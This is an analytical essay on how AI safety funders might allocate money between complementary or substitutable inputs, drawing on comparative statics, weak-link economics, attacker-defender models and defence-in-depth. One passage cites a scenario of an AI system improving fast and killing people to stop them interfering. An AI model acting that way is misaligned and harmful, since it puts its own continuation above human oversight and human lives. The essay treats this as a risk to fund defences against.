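When the total is fixed, the two inputs cannot both rise. A larger budget could increase every input, but the proof that it does fails too, for the same reason. Quah (2003), in *Comparative Statics with Concave and Supermodular Functions*, discusses this problem through the example of a shopper whose income rises and who may or may not buy more of everything. The published version, *The Comparative Statics of Constrained Optimization Problems* (2007), proves that every input does get more if the payoff is supermodular and also has diminishing returns of a certain kind.

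Suppose (7, 3) is the best way to spend 10, the budget grows to 12, and somebody proposes (4, 8), which cuts input 1. The standard comparison is with (7, 8) and (4, 3), which form a rectangle with the first two plans. To fit the two budgets, Quah moves (7, 8) to (7, 5), which costs 12, and (4, 3) to (4, 6), which costs 10. These and the first two plans form a parallelogram.

Since (7, 3) was the best use of 10, it is at least as good as (4, 6), so moving 3 units from input 2 to input 1 did not lower the payoff. When the total is 12, the same move turns (4, 8) into (7, 5), with 2 more units of input 2 both before and after. Those 2 units make the 3 units added to input 1 more productive, because the inputs are complements. They also make losing 3 units of input 2 less harmful, because input 2 has diminishing returns. So (7, 5) is at least as good as (4, 8), and the funder gains nothing by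 cutting input 1.

The argument needs only a fairly mild form of diminishing returns. With any one input held fixed, the payoff must be concave as the funder increases the others together. The payoff x1x2 qualifies because a constant marginal return counts as diminishing here, even though the payoff accelerates when both inputs rise. In one of Quah's applications, a firm divides a given number of workers among several uses, and every use gets more workers when the total rises. A safety organisation dividing its researchers among teams has the same problem.

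Without diminishing returns, a larger budget can reduce the optimal spending on an input. Suppose the payoff is 3x1 + x2²/4, so the inputs do not interact and input 2 has increasing returns. With a budget of 10, the funder should put everything in input 1, which gives 30, rather than input 2, which gives 25. With a budget of 20, everything should go to input 2, which gives 100 rather than 60. The best choice switches from input 1 to input 2 at a budget of 12.

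Indivisible inputs cause a related problem. *Directional Monotone Comparative Statics* (Barthel and Sabarwal, 2017) extends Quah's result to cases where up to two inputs come only in whole units, and shows that its method does not cover three. For example, suppose three indivisible measures cost 1 unit each. A monitoring tool is worth 3 whatever else is in place, while a reporting law and an office to enforce it are worth 5 together and nothing separately. This payoff is supermodular. With 1 unit, the funder should buy the tool. With 2 units, it should drop the tool and buy the law and the office, because 5 is more than 3, so a grantee can lose its funding as the budget grows without having done anything wrong. With 3 units, the funder should buy all three, for a total of 8.

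In the older theory, when several plans tie for best, one of them is the largest, and funders can agree on it. Quah points out in *Additional Notes on the Comparative Statics of Constrained Optimization Problems* that a fixed budget can also leave no largest plan. With the payoff x² + y² + xy and a budget of 10, the best plans are (10, 0) and (0, 10), and neither is at least as large as the other in both investments. If two funders with 5 units each aim for different plans, the result is (5, 5), the worst split of the budget.

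### Two risky investments

Two assets held by a risk-averse investor are not complements, even if their returns are independent. Both add to the same wealth, and an extra unit of money matters less to a richer person, so holding more of one asset lowers the value of adding to the other. The supermodular condition fails, so Quah's simplest result does not apply.

Quah gets around this with a weaker condition that depends only on how the investor ranks portfolios. The investor must become more willing to give up asset A for asset B as the holding of A grows. Quah's supplement to the 2007 paper shows that this holds for a choice between a safe and a risky asset if risk aversion does not rise with wealth. Economists already knew that such an investor puts more into the risky asset as the budget grows. Quah extends this result to two risky assets. One pays a fixed sum in money and the other a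 random sum, and the same uncertain price level affects the real value of both. The investor again buys more of the riskier asset when richer.

The mean-variance rule with a fixed g gives no such guarantee, because the penalty grows with the square of the money. Suppose investment 1 has a variance of 4, investment 2 has a variance of 1, and their covariance is 1.5. Investment 1 returns 3 more per unit than investment 2, and g is 0.2. A budget of 10 is split 5 and 5, but a budget of 12 is split 4.5 and 7.5, so the investment with the higher return gets less money as the budget grows. With an interaction of 0.2, the split is still 5 and 5 for a budget of 10, but it becomes 5.25 and 6.75 for a budget of 12, so both investments get more money.

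The interaction has some of the same effect as falling risk aversion in Quah's result. Without the interaction, a funder could keep the split at half and half for any budget by lowering g in inverse proportion to the budget.

### When the interaction is uncertain

So far we have assumed that the funder knows c. In practice c is a guess, and uncertainty about it adds variance to the payoff. Brainard (1967), in *Uncertainty and the effectiveness of policy*, studied this kind of problem for a policymaker who does not know exactly how the economy will respond to each instrument. He found that the best policy generally uses all the instruments, even to hit a single target.

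In the simplest version, set out in *The Implications of Uncertainty for Monetary Policy* (1999), a policymaker uses one instrument of uncertain effectiveness to minimise the expected squared distance from a target. Suppose the target is 10 away, and each unit of the instrument moves the economy by 1 on average with a standard deviation of 0.5. The expected squared miss from using i units is (10 − i)² + 0.25i². This is smallest at 8 units, not 10, because using more of the instrument adds uncertainty about the outcome.

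For the safety funder, suppose c is equally likely to be 0.5 or zero, independently of everything else. Its mean is 0.25 and its variance is 0.0625. The term c x1x2 then adds 0.0625 × (x1x2)² to the variance of the payoff, an amount that is largest at an even split. In the worked example with g at 0.2, an interaction known to be 0.25 gave a split of 6.4 and 3.6. The uncertain interaction gives 8.1 and 1.9, which cuts investment 2's money by nearly half.

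This caution applies only to a funder who penalises variance. When g is zero, only the average of c matters, and the split is 7 and 3 whether c is certain or not. Brainard's policymaker loses by missing a target in either direction, whereas a funder can't reduce the risk of catastrophe by too much.

Even a funder indifferent to variance would pay to learn c. If the funder knew that c was 0.5, the best split would be 6 and 4, with a payoff of 38. If the funder knew that c was zero, everything would go to investment 1, with a payoff of 30. The average of these payoffs is 34, compared with 32.25 for choosing without knowing c. The funder should therefore be willing to spend up to about 0.44 of the 10 units on a study, assuming it reveals the value of c and causes no delay.

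### When large projects compete for the same resources

Interactions can arise even between projects that have no technical connection. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck 2015) examines which of several possible disasters, such as pandemics, nuclear terrorism and climate catastrophe, a society should pay to prevent. It shows that the usual advice, to prevent each disaster when the benefit of doing so exceeds the cost, can be wrong when the projects are large compared with the economy.

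Their simplest case has two catastrophes, each certain to halve consumption at some future date. Preventing either one costs 35% of consumption now and at that date. Facing both, society would pay up to 40% to prevent one of them, so each passes a cost-benefit test. But it would pay only 60% to prevent both, not 80%. After giving up 40% for one, it would give up at most a third of what is left for the other, which is less than the 35% cost, so the best choice is to prevent exactly one.

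Two effects produce this result. Society is poorer once it has paid for one project, so paying for the next lowers welfare more. Preventing one catastrophe also makes society richer in the future, so the other would do less damage to welfare. If only one catastrophe existed, society would pay 33% to prevent it, compared with 40% when there is a second one.

The general rule uses two numbers for each catastrophe. Let w be the largest share of consumption that society would give up for good to prevent it, and t the share that prevention actually costs. Martin and Pindyck convert both into welfare terms with η, which measures how fast the value of extra consumption falls as people become richer:

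b = (1 − w)^(1 − η) − 1 and k = (1 − t)^(1 − η) − 1.

Society should then choose the set of catastrophes that maximises

(1 + the sum of the b's) / (the product of the (1 + k)'s).

The rule, summarised as "benefits add, costs multiply", applies when η is greater than 1. If η equals 1, the ordinary test works again.

Suppose one large catastrophe has b = 1 and k = 0.5, and two smaller ones each have b = 0.6 and k = 0.25. When η = 2, preventing the large one costs a third of consumption and is worth half of it, while preventing a smaller one costs a fifth and is worth three-eighths.

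| Catastrophes prevented | Value of the rule |
|---|---|
| None | 1.00 |
| One smaller | 1.28 |
| The large one | 1.33 |
| All three | 1.37 |
| The large one and one smaller | 1.39 |
| Both smaller ones | 1.41 |

A society that starts with the best single project prevents the large catastrophe, then one smaller one, and stops there because preventing the last would lower the total. It therefore misses the best plan, which is to prevent only the two smaller ones. A project is worth adding only if b/k is greater than 1 plus the benefits already secured. Once society has prevented both smaller catastrophes, b/k must be greater than 2.2, and for the large one it is 2.

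Martin and Pindyck also apply the rule to rough estimates for seven real threats. With η at 2, society should prevent pandemics, nuclear terrorism, bioterrorism, floods and storms, but not earthquakes or a climate catastrophe. With η at 4, it should prevent the climate catastrophe but not bioterrorism, storms or earthquakes. All seven threats pass the ordinary test at both values of η. Martin and Pindyck call the numbers speculative, and for bioterrorism and nuclear terrorism they rely on a few authors' subjective estimates.

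A project can reduce a risk without eliminating it. If the cost of reducing a risk builds up steadily, the best plan normally prevents some catastrophes completely, leaves others alone and reduces at most one in part. In one example with two catastrophes, a society that must either fully prevent each one or do nothing about it prevents only the second. If it can reduce risks in part, it prevents the first completely and cuts the second by 37%.

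This effect is negligible for most safety funders because it comes from projects that take a noticeable share of total consumption, which a foundation's grants do not. It would matter to a government considering several programmes that each cost a few percent of GDP. The 1% of GDP that Jones recommends spending on AI risk is near the bottom of that range, although many small projects can together have the same effect. If preventing each small catastrophe has a benefit of 2% of consumption and a cost of 1.5%, society should prevent about 17 of them when η is 2 but only 6 when η is 4, even if there are more.

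The result also depends on whether humanity would survive the catastrophe. Martin and Pindyck model survivable losses of consumption, and convert deaths into equivalent losses. With such losses, preventing one disaster makes preventing the next less urgent. The opposite holds if either disaster would cause extinction. Suppose there are two independent extinction risks, each with a 50% chance of happening. The chance of survival is 25% if society prevents neither, 50% if it prevents one and 100% if it prevents both. Preventing the second adds twice as much to the chance of survival as preventing the first, so the two projects are complements.

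## When to fund the scarcest input

With an interaction term c × x1 × x2, more of a plentiful input always raises the payoff, provided there is some of the other input. But many real inputs stop helping once there is more than can be used with the other input. If an evaluation programme needs two units of computing power for every unit of staff time, computing power beyond that ratio adds nothing.

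Economists call this fixed proportions, or Leontief production, after the economist Wassily Leontief. If each unit of output takes a1 units of input 1 and a2 units of input 2, then

payoff = min(x1/a1, x2/a2),

where min means the smaller of the two numbers. The scarcest input is the one whose stock is lowest relative to the amount required.

In the evaluation programme, each unit of output requires 2 units of computing power (a1 = 2) and 1 of staff time (a2 = 1), both measured in money. Suppose the stocks are 80 units of computing power and 20 of staff time. There is enough computing power for 40 units of output but only enough staff time for 20, so the payoff is 20. A funder with a budget of 10 should spend all of it on staff, which raises the payoff to 30. Spending it all on computing power would add nothing, and dividing it in the required ratio, 6.7 to 3.3, would raise the payoff only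 to 23.3.

A funder with 50 units can do more than close the gap. The stocks and the budget total 150, and the required ratio divides that into 100 for computing power and 50 for staff, so the funder should put 20 into computing power and 30 into staff.

| Budget | To computing power | To staff | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 30 |
| 20 | 0 | 20 | 40 |
| 35 | 10 | 25 | 45 |
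| 50 | 20 | 30 | 50 |

"Fund the scarcest input" and "spread money in balance" are therefore the same rule applied to budgets of different sizes. In both cases the funder brings the total stocks as close to the required ratio as the budget allows. With more than two inputs, the funder gives money to the scarcest until it is no scarcer than the next scarcest, then to both, and so on.

The first 20 units of the scarce input raise the payoff by 1 each. Later units add an average of 1/3 each when split between the inputs in the right ratio, so a funder gets three times as much for the money while the gap remains. Once the gap closes, grants assessed one at a time look worthless, as the testing programme and the rule did earlier. With stocks of 100 and 50, one more unit of either input adds nothing, but three units split in the same two-to-one ratio add 1.

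### Between fixed proportions and easy replacement

Staff can usually save some computing power by designing smaller tests, so fixed proportions are an extreme case. The constant-elasticity function covers the whole range:

payoff = (w1x1^r + w2x2^r)^(1/r), with r = 1 − 1/s.

The weights w1 and w2 sum to 1 and express how important each input is. The elasticity of substitution, s, measures how easily one input replaces the other. If the price of one input rises by 1% relative to the other, the best ratio of the two shifts by about s% towards the other input. As s approaches zero, the payoff approaches the smaller of x1 and x2, which is the fixed-proportions case with a required ratio of 1 to 1. The formula is undefined when s is exactly 1, so the payoff there is taken to be its limit, x1^w1 × x2^w2.

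The marginal return on input 2, divided by the marginal return on input 1, is

(w2/w1) × (x1/x2)^(1/s).

At the best split this equals 1, so the best ratio x1/x2 is (w1/w2)^s. With equal weights and stocks of 80 and 20, the scarce input's advantage is 4^(1/s):

| Elasticity | Return on the scarce input, relative to the other | Payoff now | With 10 more of the plentiful input | With 10 more of the scarce input |
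|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 times | 45 | 48.7 | 52.0 |
| 1 | 4 times | 40 | 42.4 | 49.0 |
| 0.5 | 16 times | 32 | 32.7 | 43.6 |
| Near 0 | No limit | 20 | 20 | 30 |

With equal weights, the best ratio is 1 to 1 at every elasticity, so any budget up to 60 should go entirely to the scarce input. The elasticity affects only how much the funder loses by spending the money differently. That loss is modest at an elasticity of 2 and nearly total at 0.5.

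When the weights differ, the funder can't identify the bottleneck from the stocks alone, because the best ratio also depends on the elasticity. Suppose input 1 has twice the weight of input 2. The best ratio of input 1 to input 2 is then 1.4 to 1 at an elasticity of 0.5, 4 to 1 at 2, and 8 to 1 at 3. If the stocks are 80 and 20, input 2 is severely short at an elasticity of 0.5, and the stocks are exactly right at 2. At 3, the funder should add to input 1, even though it is already more plentiful.

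Economists often call inputs substitutes when the elasticity of substitution is above 1, but in this function they are still complements by Edgeworth's definition at any finite elasticity.

### Complements in production, substitutes in risk reduction

A safety funder usually cares about reducing risk, and the first units of good safety work may reduce risk more than later ones do. If so, inputs that are complements in producing safety work can be substitutes in reducing risk.

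Suppose output is the square root of x1 × x2, and the risk of catastrophe is 160% divided by output. (The formula makes sense only when output is above 1.6.) With 4 units of each input, output is 4 and the risk is 40%. Raising input 1 from 4 to 16 has these effects:

| Stock of input 2 | Output | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | From 4 to 8 | From 40% to 20% |
| 16 | From 8 to 16 | From 20% to 10% |

The same increase in input 1 adds twice as much output but removes half as much risk when there is more of input 2, so the inputs are complements in production and substitutes in risk reduction.

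More generally, if the value of output is output raised to the power t, the payoff is supermodular only if 1/s is at least 1 − t. Here 1/s measures how strongly the inputs complement each other, and 1 − t measures how fast extra output loses value. In the example, s is 1 and t is −1, with a minus sign in front of the power because less risk is better. The condition fails because 1/s is 1 and 1 − t is 2. With fixed proportions, 1/s is infinite, so the inputs stay complements however fast extra output loses value.

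The best way to divide a given budget does not change, because raising output to a power does not change how the plans rank. In the example, if 20 units are spent from scratch, an even split gives a risk of 16%, while a split of 16 and 4 gives 20%.

A funder's best response to other people's spending depends on whether its safety budget is fixed. Suppose another funder adds a large amount of input 1. A funder with a fixed safety budget should move money towards input 2, which is now relatively scarcer. But each unit of input 2 now removes less risk than it did before, so a funder who can also spend on other causes may do best to cut its safety spending.

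### What other funders have already paid for

The 80 and 20 in the main example include what other funders have already paid for, but only the part the project can use. For example, computing power that an AI company keeps for its own researchers is not part of an outside evaluator's stock.

Several funders acting at once can overfund the scarcest input even if they all know the current stocks. Suppose five funders have 10 units each, and all see that staff are scarce. If each gives everything to staff, the stocks become 80 and 70, and the payoff is 40, though the same money could have produced 50. If they give in turn, each looking at the updated stocks, the first two close the gap, the other three divide their money 2 to 1, and the payoff is 50. Economists study a similar problem in laboratory weakest-link games, in which the smallest contribution sets the payoff for the whole group.

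By contrast, when a large funder always restores the balance, a small funder's choice of input makes no difference. Suppose the large funder has 50 units and the small one has 10. If the small funder gives to staff, the large one gives 27 to computing power and 23 to staff. If the small funder gives to computing power, the large one gives 17 to computing power and 33 to staff. Either way, the field ends up with 107 units for computing power and 53 for staff. The small funder's money still raises the payoff from 50 to 53.3.

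### When money does not expand the scarce input

So far we have assumed that one unit of money buys one unit of either input. Suppose instead that it buys only k units of the scarce one. With stocks of 80 and 20, as in the table, the scarce input is still the better buy if k is above 1/2 at an elasticity of 2, above 1/4 at 1, and above 1/16 at 0.5. With fixed proportions it is the better buy at any k above zero, because more of the abundant input adds nothing to the payoff. But if k is 0.01, each unit of money spent on the scarce input raises the payoff by only 0.01, and the funder should probably look for a different programme.

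The value of k is probably low for experienced researchers. Training them takes years, and a generous salary may just move a researcher from one safety organisation to another without increasing the number in the field.

Whether the scarcest input is the best buy also depends on its price. The economist Charles Jones, whose estimate of the value of reducing AI risk appeared at the start, points out in his 2026 talk *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that scarce links earn high returns. If the scarce input has sixteen times the marginal return of the other but also costs sixteen times as much, neither is the better buy. A funder gains from a shortage only where the input's price doesn't yet fully reflect it, or where no market exists, as with most policy work.

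A funder who cannot buy more of the scarce input can sometimes reduce the amount required. In the 80 and 20 example, better testing tools that halved the staff time needed per unit of output would raise the payoff from 20 to 40, the same gain as adding 20 units of staff. Spending on the tools may look like spending on the plentiful input, but all of its value comes from saving staff time.

### Misjudged bottlenecks

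*Misperceiving Interactions Among Complements and Substitutes* (Siggelkow, 2002) models firms that misjudge how their activities interact, and finds that mistakes about complements cost more than mistakes about substitutes. Firms should therefore spend more on learning about interactions among complements. Rewarding each division for its own results also makes more sense when the divisions' products are substitutes. As interactions get stronger, systems of complements become more fragile, whereas systems of substitutes can become more stable.

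The earlier payoff, x1 + x2 + c x1x2 − x1²/2 − x2²/2, illustrates the asymmetry. The best amount of each input is 1/(1 − c). Suppose the funder's estimate of c is 0.2 too low.

| True c | Estimated c | Best amount of each | Amount bought | Best payoff | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 2 | 1.43 | 2 | 0.16 |
| −0.5 | −0.7 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.01 |

When two inputs are complements, buying too little of one lowers the value of buying more of the other, so it looks right to buy too little of that one too. Substitutes limit the damage, because a shortfall in one makes the other more valuable.

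Rahmandad's simulated landscapes gave the opposite result, probably because their best plans lay at the extremes, where a moderate mistake often left the choice of plan unchanged. The funder in the table can adjust every amount, so every mistake changes what they spend. The loss in the table comes entirely from spending the wrong total. With a fixed budget, the funder would have split the money evenly under any of these estimates and lost nothing.

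When the budget is fixed, the dangerous mistake is misjudging the required ratio of inputs. Suppose a funder assumes the evaluation programme needs two units of computing power per unit of staff time, when it needs five. With 80 units of computing power and 20 of staff time, the funder would conclude that staff are scarce. But the computing power supports only 16 units of output, so spending 10 units on staff achieves nothing. A rough check is to see which input is idle. If machines are free most nights, staff are scarce, and if staff are waiting for machines, computing power is scarce.

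The required ratio can also depend on the strategy. Porter and Siggelkow compare two successful American wine companies. Robert Mondavi ages its wine in small oak barrels and handles its grapes by hand, while E. & J. Gallo buys most of its grapes at arm's length and runs plants that resemble oil refineries. A shortage of barrels would hold back Mondavi but hardly affect Gallo. Similarly, a shortage of people who can interpret the internal workings of AI models is a much bigger bottleneck for a plan that relies on understanding the models than for one that relies on restricting what they can access.

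A small trial can also make a useful input look worthless. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) applies fixed proportions to work that people share with AI. In its model, a firm must complete every step in a sequence, and a worker must check AI's output. If AI does several consecutive steps, the worker checks only the last one, so a longer chain needs no more checking.

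Suppose a job has three steps that take a person 10 minutes each, checking AI output takes 9 minutes whether it covers one step or all three, and a failed check means starting the AI steps again. Giving AI a single step saves time on average only if AI gets it right more than 90% of the time, but giving it all three saves time once its success rate per step passes about 67%. Raising the rate from 50% to 66% therefore saves nothing, while raising it from 66% to 80% cuts the average time from 30 minutes to under 18. Demirer and colleagues' data on how firms use AI are consistent with this account. Steps done by AI appear next to one another far more often than they would by chance, and AI is more likely to do a step when it also does the neighbouring ones. A funder who sees no gain from a modest improvement in automated testing therefore has only weak evidence against a larger improvement.

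### Jones on weak links

Jones's weak-link economics applies the constant-elasticity function to a whole economy, treating production as a large set of tasks with an elasticity below 1. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, ask what happens if machines become infinitely good at some of the tasks. When the elasticity is below 1, r is negative, so an infinite amount of a task makes its term in the sum zero. The other terms remain, and output stays finite. If the automated tasks account for a given share of total costs, output is multiplied by

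(1/(1 − share))^(s/(1 − s)).

In the example with stocks of 80 and 20 and an elasticity of 0.5, ten more units of the scarce input would raise the payoff from 32 to 43.6, while unlimited amounts of the plentiful input would raise it only to 40.

Software is about 2% of US GDP. With an elasticity of 0.5, infinitely productive software would raise GDP by only 2%. Jones and Tonetti then assume that AI does all cognitive work, a third of GDP, with infinite productivity. At their preferred elasticity of 0.3, GDP rises by about 19%. The version of Jones's argument in the summer 2026 issue of the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* also gets 19%, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), but with cognitive work at half of all inputs. The formula gives that figure at an elasticity of 0.2, so the lower elasticity offsets the larger share.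 The elasticity matters a great deal, since at 0.75 automating the same third of GDP would more than triple output.

The evidence for a low elasticity is partly indirect. Computing power in the economy has grown enormously, yet the share of business income that goes to computers fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. Jones and Tonetti read this as a sign that the elasticity is below 1, because in that case an input's share of income shrinks as it becomes more plentiful. They also cite studies of how capital replaces labour, which mostly find values between 0.3 and 0.7. These figures describe the whole economy, and estimates for AI research rest on other data.

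Jones and Tonetti's history of US growth bears more directly on funding. They calculate that if no more tasks had been automated after 1950, the private business sector would have lost at least 87% of its later productivity growth, even with machines improving as fast as they did. Most of the gain came from automating tasks that had been holding output back. The estimate depends on ChatGPT's judgement of which tasks were automated in which decade. If automation went only half as fast as those judgements imply, machines' annual productivity growth could have exceeded people's by as little as 0.1 percentage points, compared with at least 3.6 in the main estimate.

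The forecasts are sensitive too. In the March 2026 paper, growth reaches nearly 10% a year by 2040 if machines everywhere improve as fast as computers have. In the talk Jones gave in May, the same scenario gives 13%. Bayesian Investor, in a blog reply to Jones titled *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), expects at least 30% by then. The two disagree mostly about how long human labour will remain the weak link. Bayesian Investor expects robots that can do general work about as well as a typical person around 2030. After that, the elasticity between human and machine tasks would no longer matter, and growth would run into other limits, such as energy. Both accept that a bottleneck holds output back while it lasts.

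A safety funder has reason to ask how long a shortage will last. If AI systems take over much of the work of safety research, researchers' time may stop being the scarce input, and computing power or people to check results may become scarce instead. Funding five years of training is therefore a bet that researchers' time will still be scarce when the training ends.

Relieving part of a shortage can raise the return on relieving the rest. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists because AI would soon read scans better. There are now more radiologists, and they earn more. Jones attributes this to radiologists' other tasks, which become more valuable when reading scans gets cheaper.

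Jones argues that weak links delay the gains from AI, because nearly all of them must be removed before growth can accelerate, but may bring the risks forward, because breaking one link is enough to do great damage. For example, somebody could use an AI that is superhuman at software engineering to hack the financial system or a virology lab. Attackers look for the weakest defence, so funders of defences have a strong reason to find it first.

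### Finding flaws and repairing them

*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, October 2026) models two inputs of this kind in a race between a defender and an attacker to find a flaw in an AI system. The defender finds flaws at a rate m. If the attacker finds the flaw first, the break-in lasts until the defender repairs the flaw, which happens at a rate u. The defender chooses both rates, and the attacker observes them before deciding how hard to search.

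The attacker gains more the longer a break-in lasts, so fast repair makes searching less worthwhile. If m × u is at least a threshold T, the attacker does not search. T rises with the value of a break-in and with how productive the search is, and falls with the cost of searching. If m × u is below T, the chance of a break-in is 1 − √(m × u / T).

Suppose T is 16, the defender has a discovery rate of 4 and a repair rate of 1, and raising either rate by one unit costs 1. Raising repair to 4 costs 3 and deters the attacker. Deterring the attacker through discovery alone would require raising it to 16, which costs 12. The defender's existing rates therefore determine where the money should go. If they are not too unequal, the cheapest way to deter an attack is to raise both until m times the unit cost of discovery equals u times the unit cost of repair.

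Deterrence may cost more than it is worth. In Majumdar and Chavan's worked example, both rates start at 1, T is 4, and each unit of time under a break-in costs the defender 8. The best plan depends on what an extra unit of each rate costs:

| Cost of discovery | Cost of repair | What to buy | Discovery rate | Repair rate | Chance of a break-in | Expected time under a break-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
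| 3 | 7 | Neither | 1 | 1 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 1.5 | 6 | Discovery | 1.78 | 1 | 33% | 0.33 |
| 3 | 2 | Repair | 1 | 1.65 | 36% | 0.22 |
| 1.5 | 2 | Both | 1.09 | 1.63 | 33% | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 2 | Both, enough to deter | 3.16 | 1.26 | 0% | 0 |

The defender should buy nothing if discovery costs 2 or more and repair costs 6 or more. Full deterrence is best if discovery costs 1 or less, or if repair costs 0.25 or less. Between these boundaries, the defender should buy one or both and accept some risk. Majumdar and Chavan chose these numbers for illustration and did not fit them to data on attacks.

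Discovery and repair are complements or substitutes depending on which loss the defender counts. They are complements if the defender counts the chance of a break-in. With T at 4, doubling discovery from 1 to 2 lowers that chance by 21 percentage points when the repair rate is 1, and by 29 points when it is 2. But they are substitutes if the defender counts the expected time under a break-in. The same doubling cuts that time by 0.21 at the lower repair rate and by only 0.15 at the higher one, because faster repair would have shortened the break-ins that discovery prevents.

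The defender's losses in Majumdar and Chavan's model depend on time, so the defender treats discovery and repair as substitutes. In one case with cheap attacks, a defender who can buy both capabilities chooses rates of 1.21 for discovery and 2.30 for repair, while a defender whose repair rate is fixed at 1 chooses a discovery rate of 2.78. Both face a 58% chance of a break-in, but the expected time under one is 0.25 for the first defender and 0.58 for the second. In another case, both defenders deter the attacker, but this costs 2.58 for the one who can buy faster repair and 3.40 for the one who cannot. In this model, being unable to expand one capability only makes protection more expensive, unlike missing an input under fixed proportions.

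In the investment model, automated testing and human red teaming (people deliberately attacking the system) add together, so the defender should buy only the one that finds more flaws per unit of money. Majumdar and Chavan's separate analysis of repeated testing gives a reason to keep both, since each method has blind spots. A flaw that neither can find stays open however much the defender spends.

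The model fits attackers who keep profiting for as long as they have access. Someone who steals an AI system's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, gets the full benefit at the moment of the break-in. Fast repair then neither reduces the loss nor discourages the attempt, so a funder worried mainly about theft should fund the search for flaws first, even where repair looks like the scarcer capability.

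## Requirements that must all hold, and defences that back each other up

Discovery and repair were complements when the defender counted break-ins and substitutes when it counted time under a break-in. The same can happen in any plan whose outcome depends on a product of probabilities. The product alone does not show that the inputs are complements, because it matters whether it gives the chance of success or the chance of failure.

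Suppose a plan has two parts that fail independently, with probabilities q1 and q2, and spending money on a part makes it less likely to fail. If the plan works only when both parts work, the parts are requirements. The plan then succeeds with probability s1 × s2, where s1 = 1 − q1 and s2 = 1 − q2 are the parts' chances of working. As shown earlier, parts whose chances of success multiply like this are complements.

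If either part alone can stop the failure, the parts are layers, and the plan fails with probability q1 × q2. Lowering q1 by one percentage point removes q2 percentage points of risk. Improving the second layer lowers q2, which reduces the return on improving the first. Layers are therefore substitutes in the risk they remove.

Suppose a system fails 20% of the time. Safeguard A lowers this to 10%, B lowers it to 8%, and the two together lower it to 4%. A halves the failure rate and B cuts it by 60%, whether or not the other is in place. In percentage points, A alone removes 10 and B alone removes 12, but together they remove 16, not 22. A removes only 4 points once B is in place, and B removes only 6 once A is in place. If each grantee reports the difference its own work makes given the other's, the credits add up to 10 points, which is less than the joint gain of 16, whereas the credits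 for the testing programme and the rule added up to more than their joint gain.

Two requirements interact strongly only when both are likely to fail. With the two 50% extinction risks discussed earlier, preventing the second adds twice as much to the chance of survival as preventing the first. If each requirement fails only 1% of the time, fixing the first adds 0.99 percentage points and fixing the second adds 1, so a funder can treat the two as separate.

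### The halving rule

In 2020 Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, described three layers that a threat has to get through before it kills everybody. Prevention keeps the catastrophe from starting, response keeps it from becoming global, and resilience keeps a global catastrophe from killing the last survivors. The probability of extinction from a given risk is

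p = c × g × e,

where c is the chance that the risk causes a catastrophe, g the chance that the catastrophe then becomes global, and e the chance that the global catastrophe then causes extinction.

Halving any one of the three factors halves p, so the funder should ask which factor it can halve the most times with its money. Absolute reductions are a poor guide. If c is 40%, g is 50% and e is 10%, then p is 2%. Taking ten percentage points off c lowers p to 1.5%, and taking ten off g lowers it to 1.6%. Taking ten off e would lower p to zero, but that would require making humanity certain to survive a global catastrophe.

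A factor close to 100% may be very hard to halve. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give the example of a large asteroid. Astronomers might detect and deflect it, and governments might secure food supplies, but an impact that causes any catastrophe will almost certainly cause a global one. They conclude that money should go to prevention and resilience, not to a futile response.

They also classify a scenario in which an AI system improves unexpectedly fast and kills people to stop them interfering with it. The damage grows in a few large steps, which leaves little time to respond, and an agent that wants no survivors can anticipate where people will hide. If g and e are both close to 1 for these reasons, most of the money goes to prevention under the halving rule.

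The rule gives no priority to the weakest layer. Suppose one part of a plan fails 40% of the time and the other 10%, and a grant can halve either rate. If the parts are layers, the joint failure rate falls from 4% to 2% whichever part gets the grant. If they are requirements, the chance of success rises from 54% to 72% if the grant goes to the weaker part, but only to 57% if it goes to the stronger one. Funding the weakest part is good advice for requirements, as it is for inputs in fixed proportions, but for layers only the cost of halving each failure rate matters.

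### When spreading across layers pays

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend spreading money over all three layers when the budget is large. They argue that returns diminish, so once the cheap improvements to one layer have been made, another layer becomes equally good value. This argument depends on how each layer's failure rate falls with spending.

Suppose the failure rate is exponential in spending, so that every unit of money halves the rate of the part that gets it, starting from certain failure. With a budget of 4, the results are:

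| Split | Chance that both layers fail | Chance that both requirements hold |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 0 | 6.25% | 0% |
| 3 and 1 | 6.25% | 43.75% |
| 2 and 2 | 6.25% | 56.25% |

The split makes no difference for layers, because the budget always buys four halvings, but the even split is best for requirements. The technology is the same in both columns.

Layers rarely cost exactly the same to improve. If halving the failure rate costs 2 units in one layer and 2.5 in the other, spending a budget of 10 units entirely on the first layer buys five halvings, for a joint failure rate of 3.1%. An even split buys four and a half, for 4.4%. Under these assumptions, a budget of any size should go entirely to the cheaper layer, so defence in depth is never the best plan.

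Splitting the budget across layers becomes the best plan if each halving of a layer's failure rate costs more than the last. Suppose a layer that receives x units of money fails with probability 1/(1 + x), so that the first halving costs 1 unit, the second 2 and the third 4. With a budget of 10, a single layer fails 9.1% of the time, while two independent layers with 5 units each both fail only 2.8% of the time. The layers are still substitutes, but spending on one lowers the return on further spending there faster than it lowers the return on the other.

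When the layers differ in cost, a funder should pay for only one until the budget passes a threshold. Suppose the first halving costs 1 unit in layer 1 but 3 units in layer 2, whose failure rate is 1/(1 + x/3). Layer 1 should get the first 2 units, after which its next halving also costs 3. A funder with 10 units should split them 6 and 4, which gives a joint failure rate of 6.1%, against 9.1% if all 10 went to layer 1. So Cotton-Barratt and colleagues are right about large budgets only if halvings become more expensive, which is plausible but which a funder would have to check for each layer.

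### Correlation

So far the parts have failed independently. Suppose instead that two events each have a 50% chance and may be correlated. If they are independent, both happen 25% of the time. If they are perfectly correlated, both happen 50% of the time, and if they are perfectly negatively correlated, they never happen together. In general, the chance that both happen is the product of their probabilities plus their covariance.

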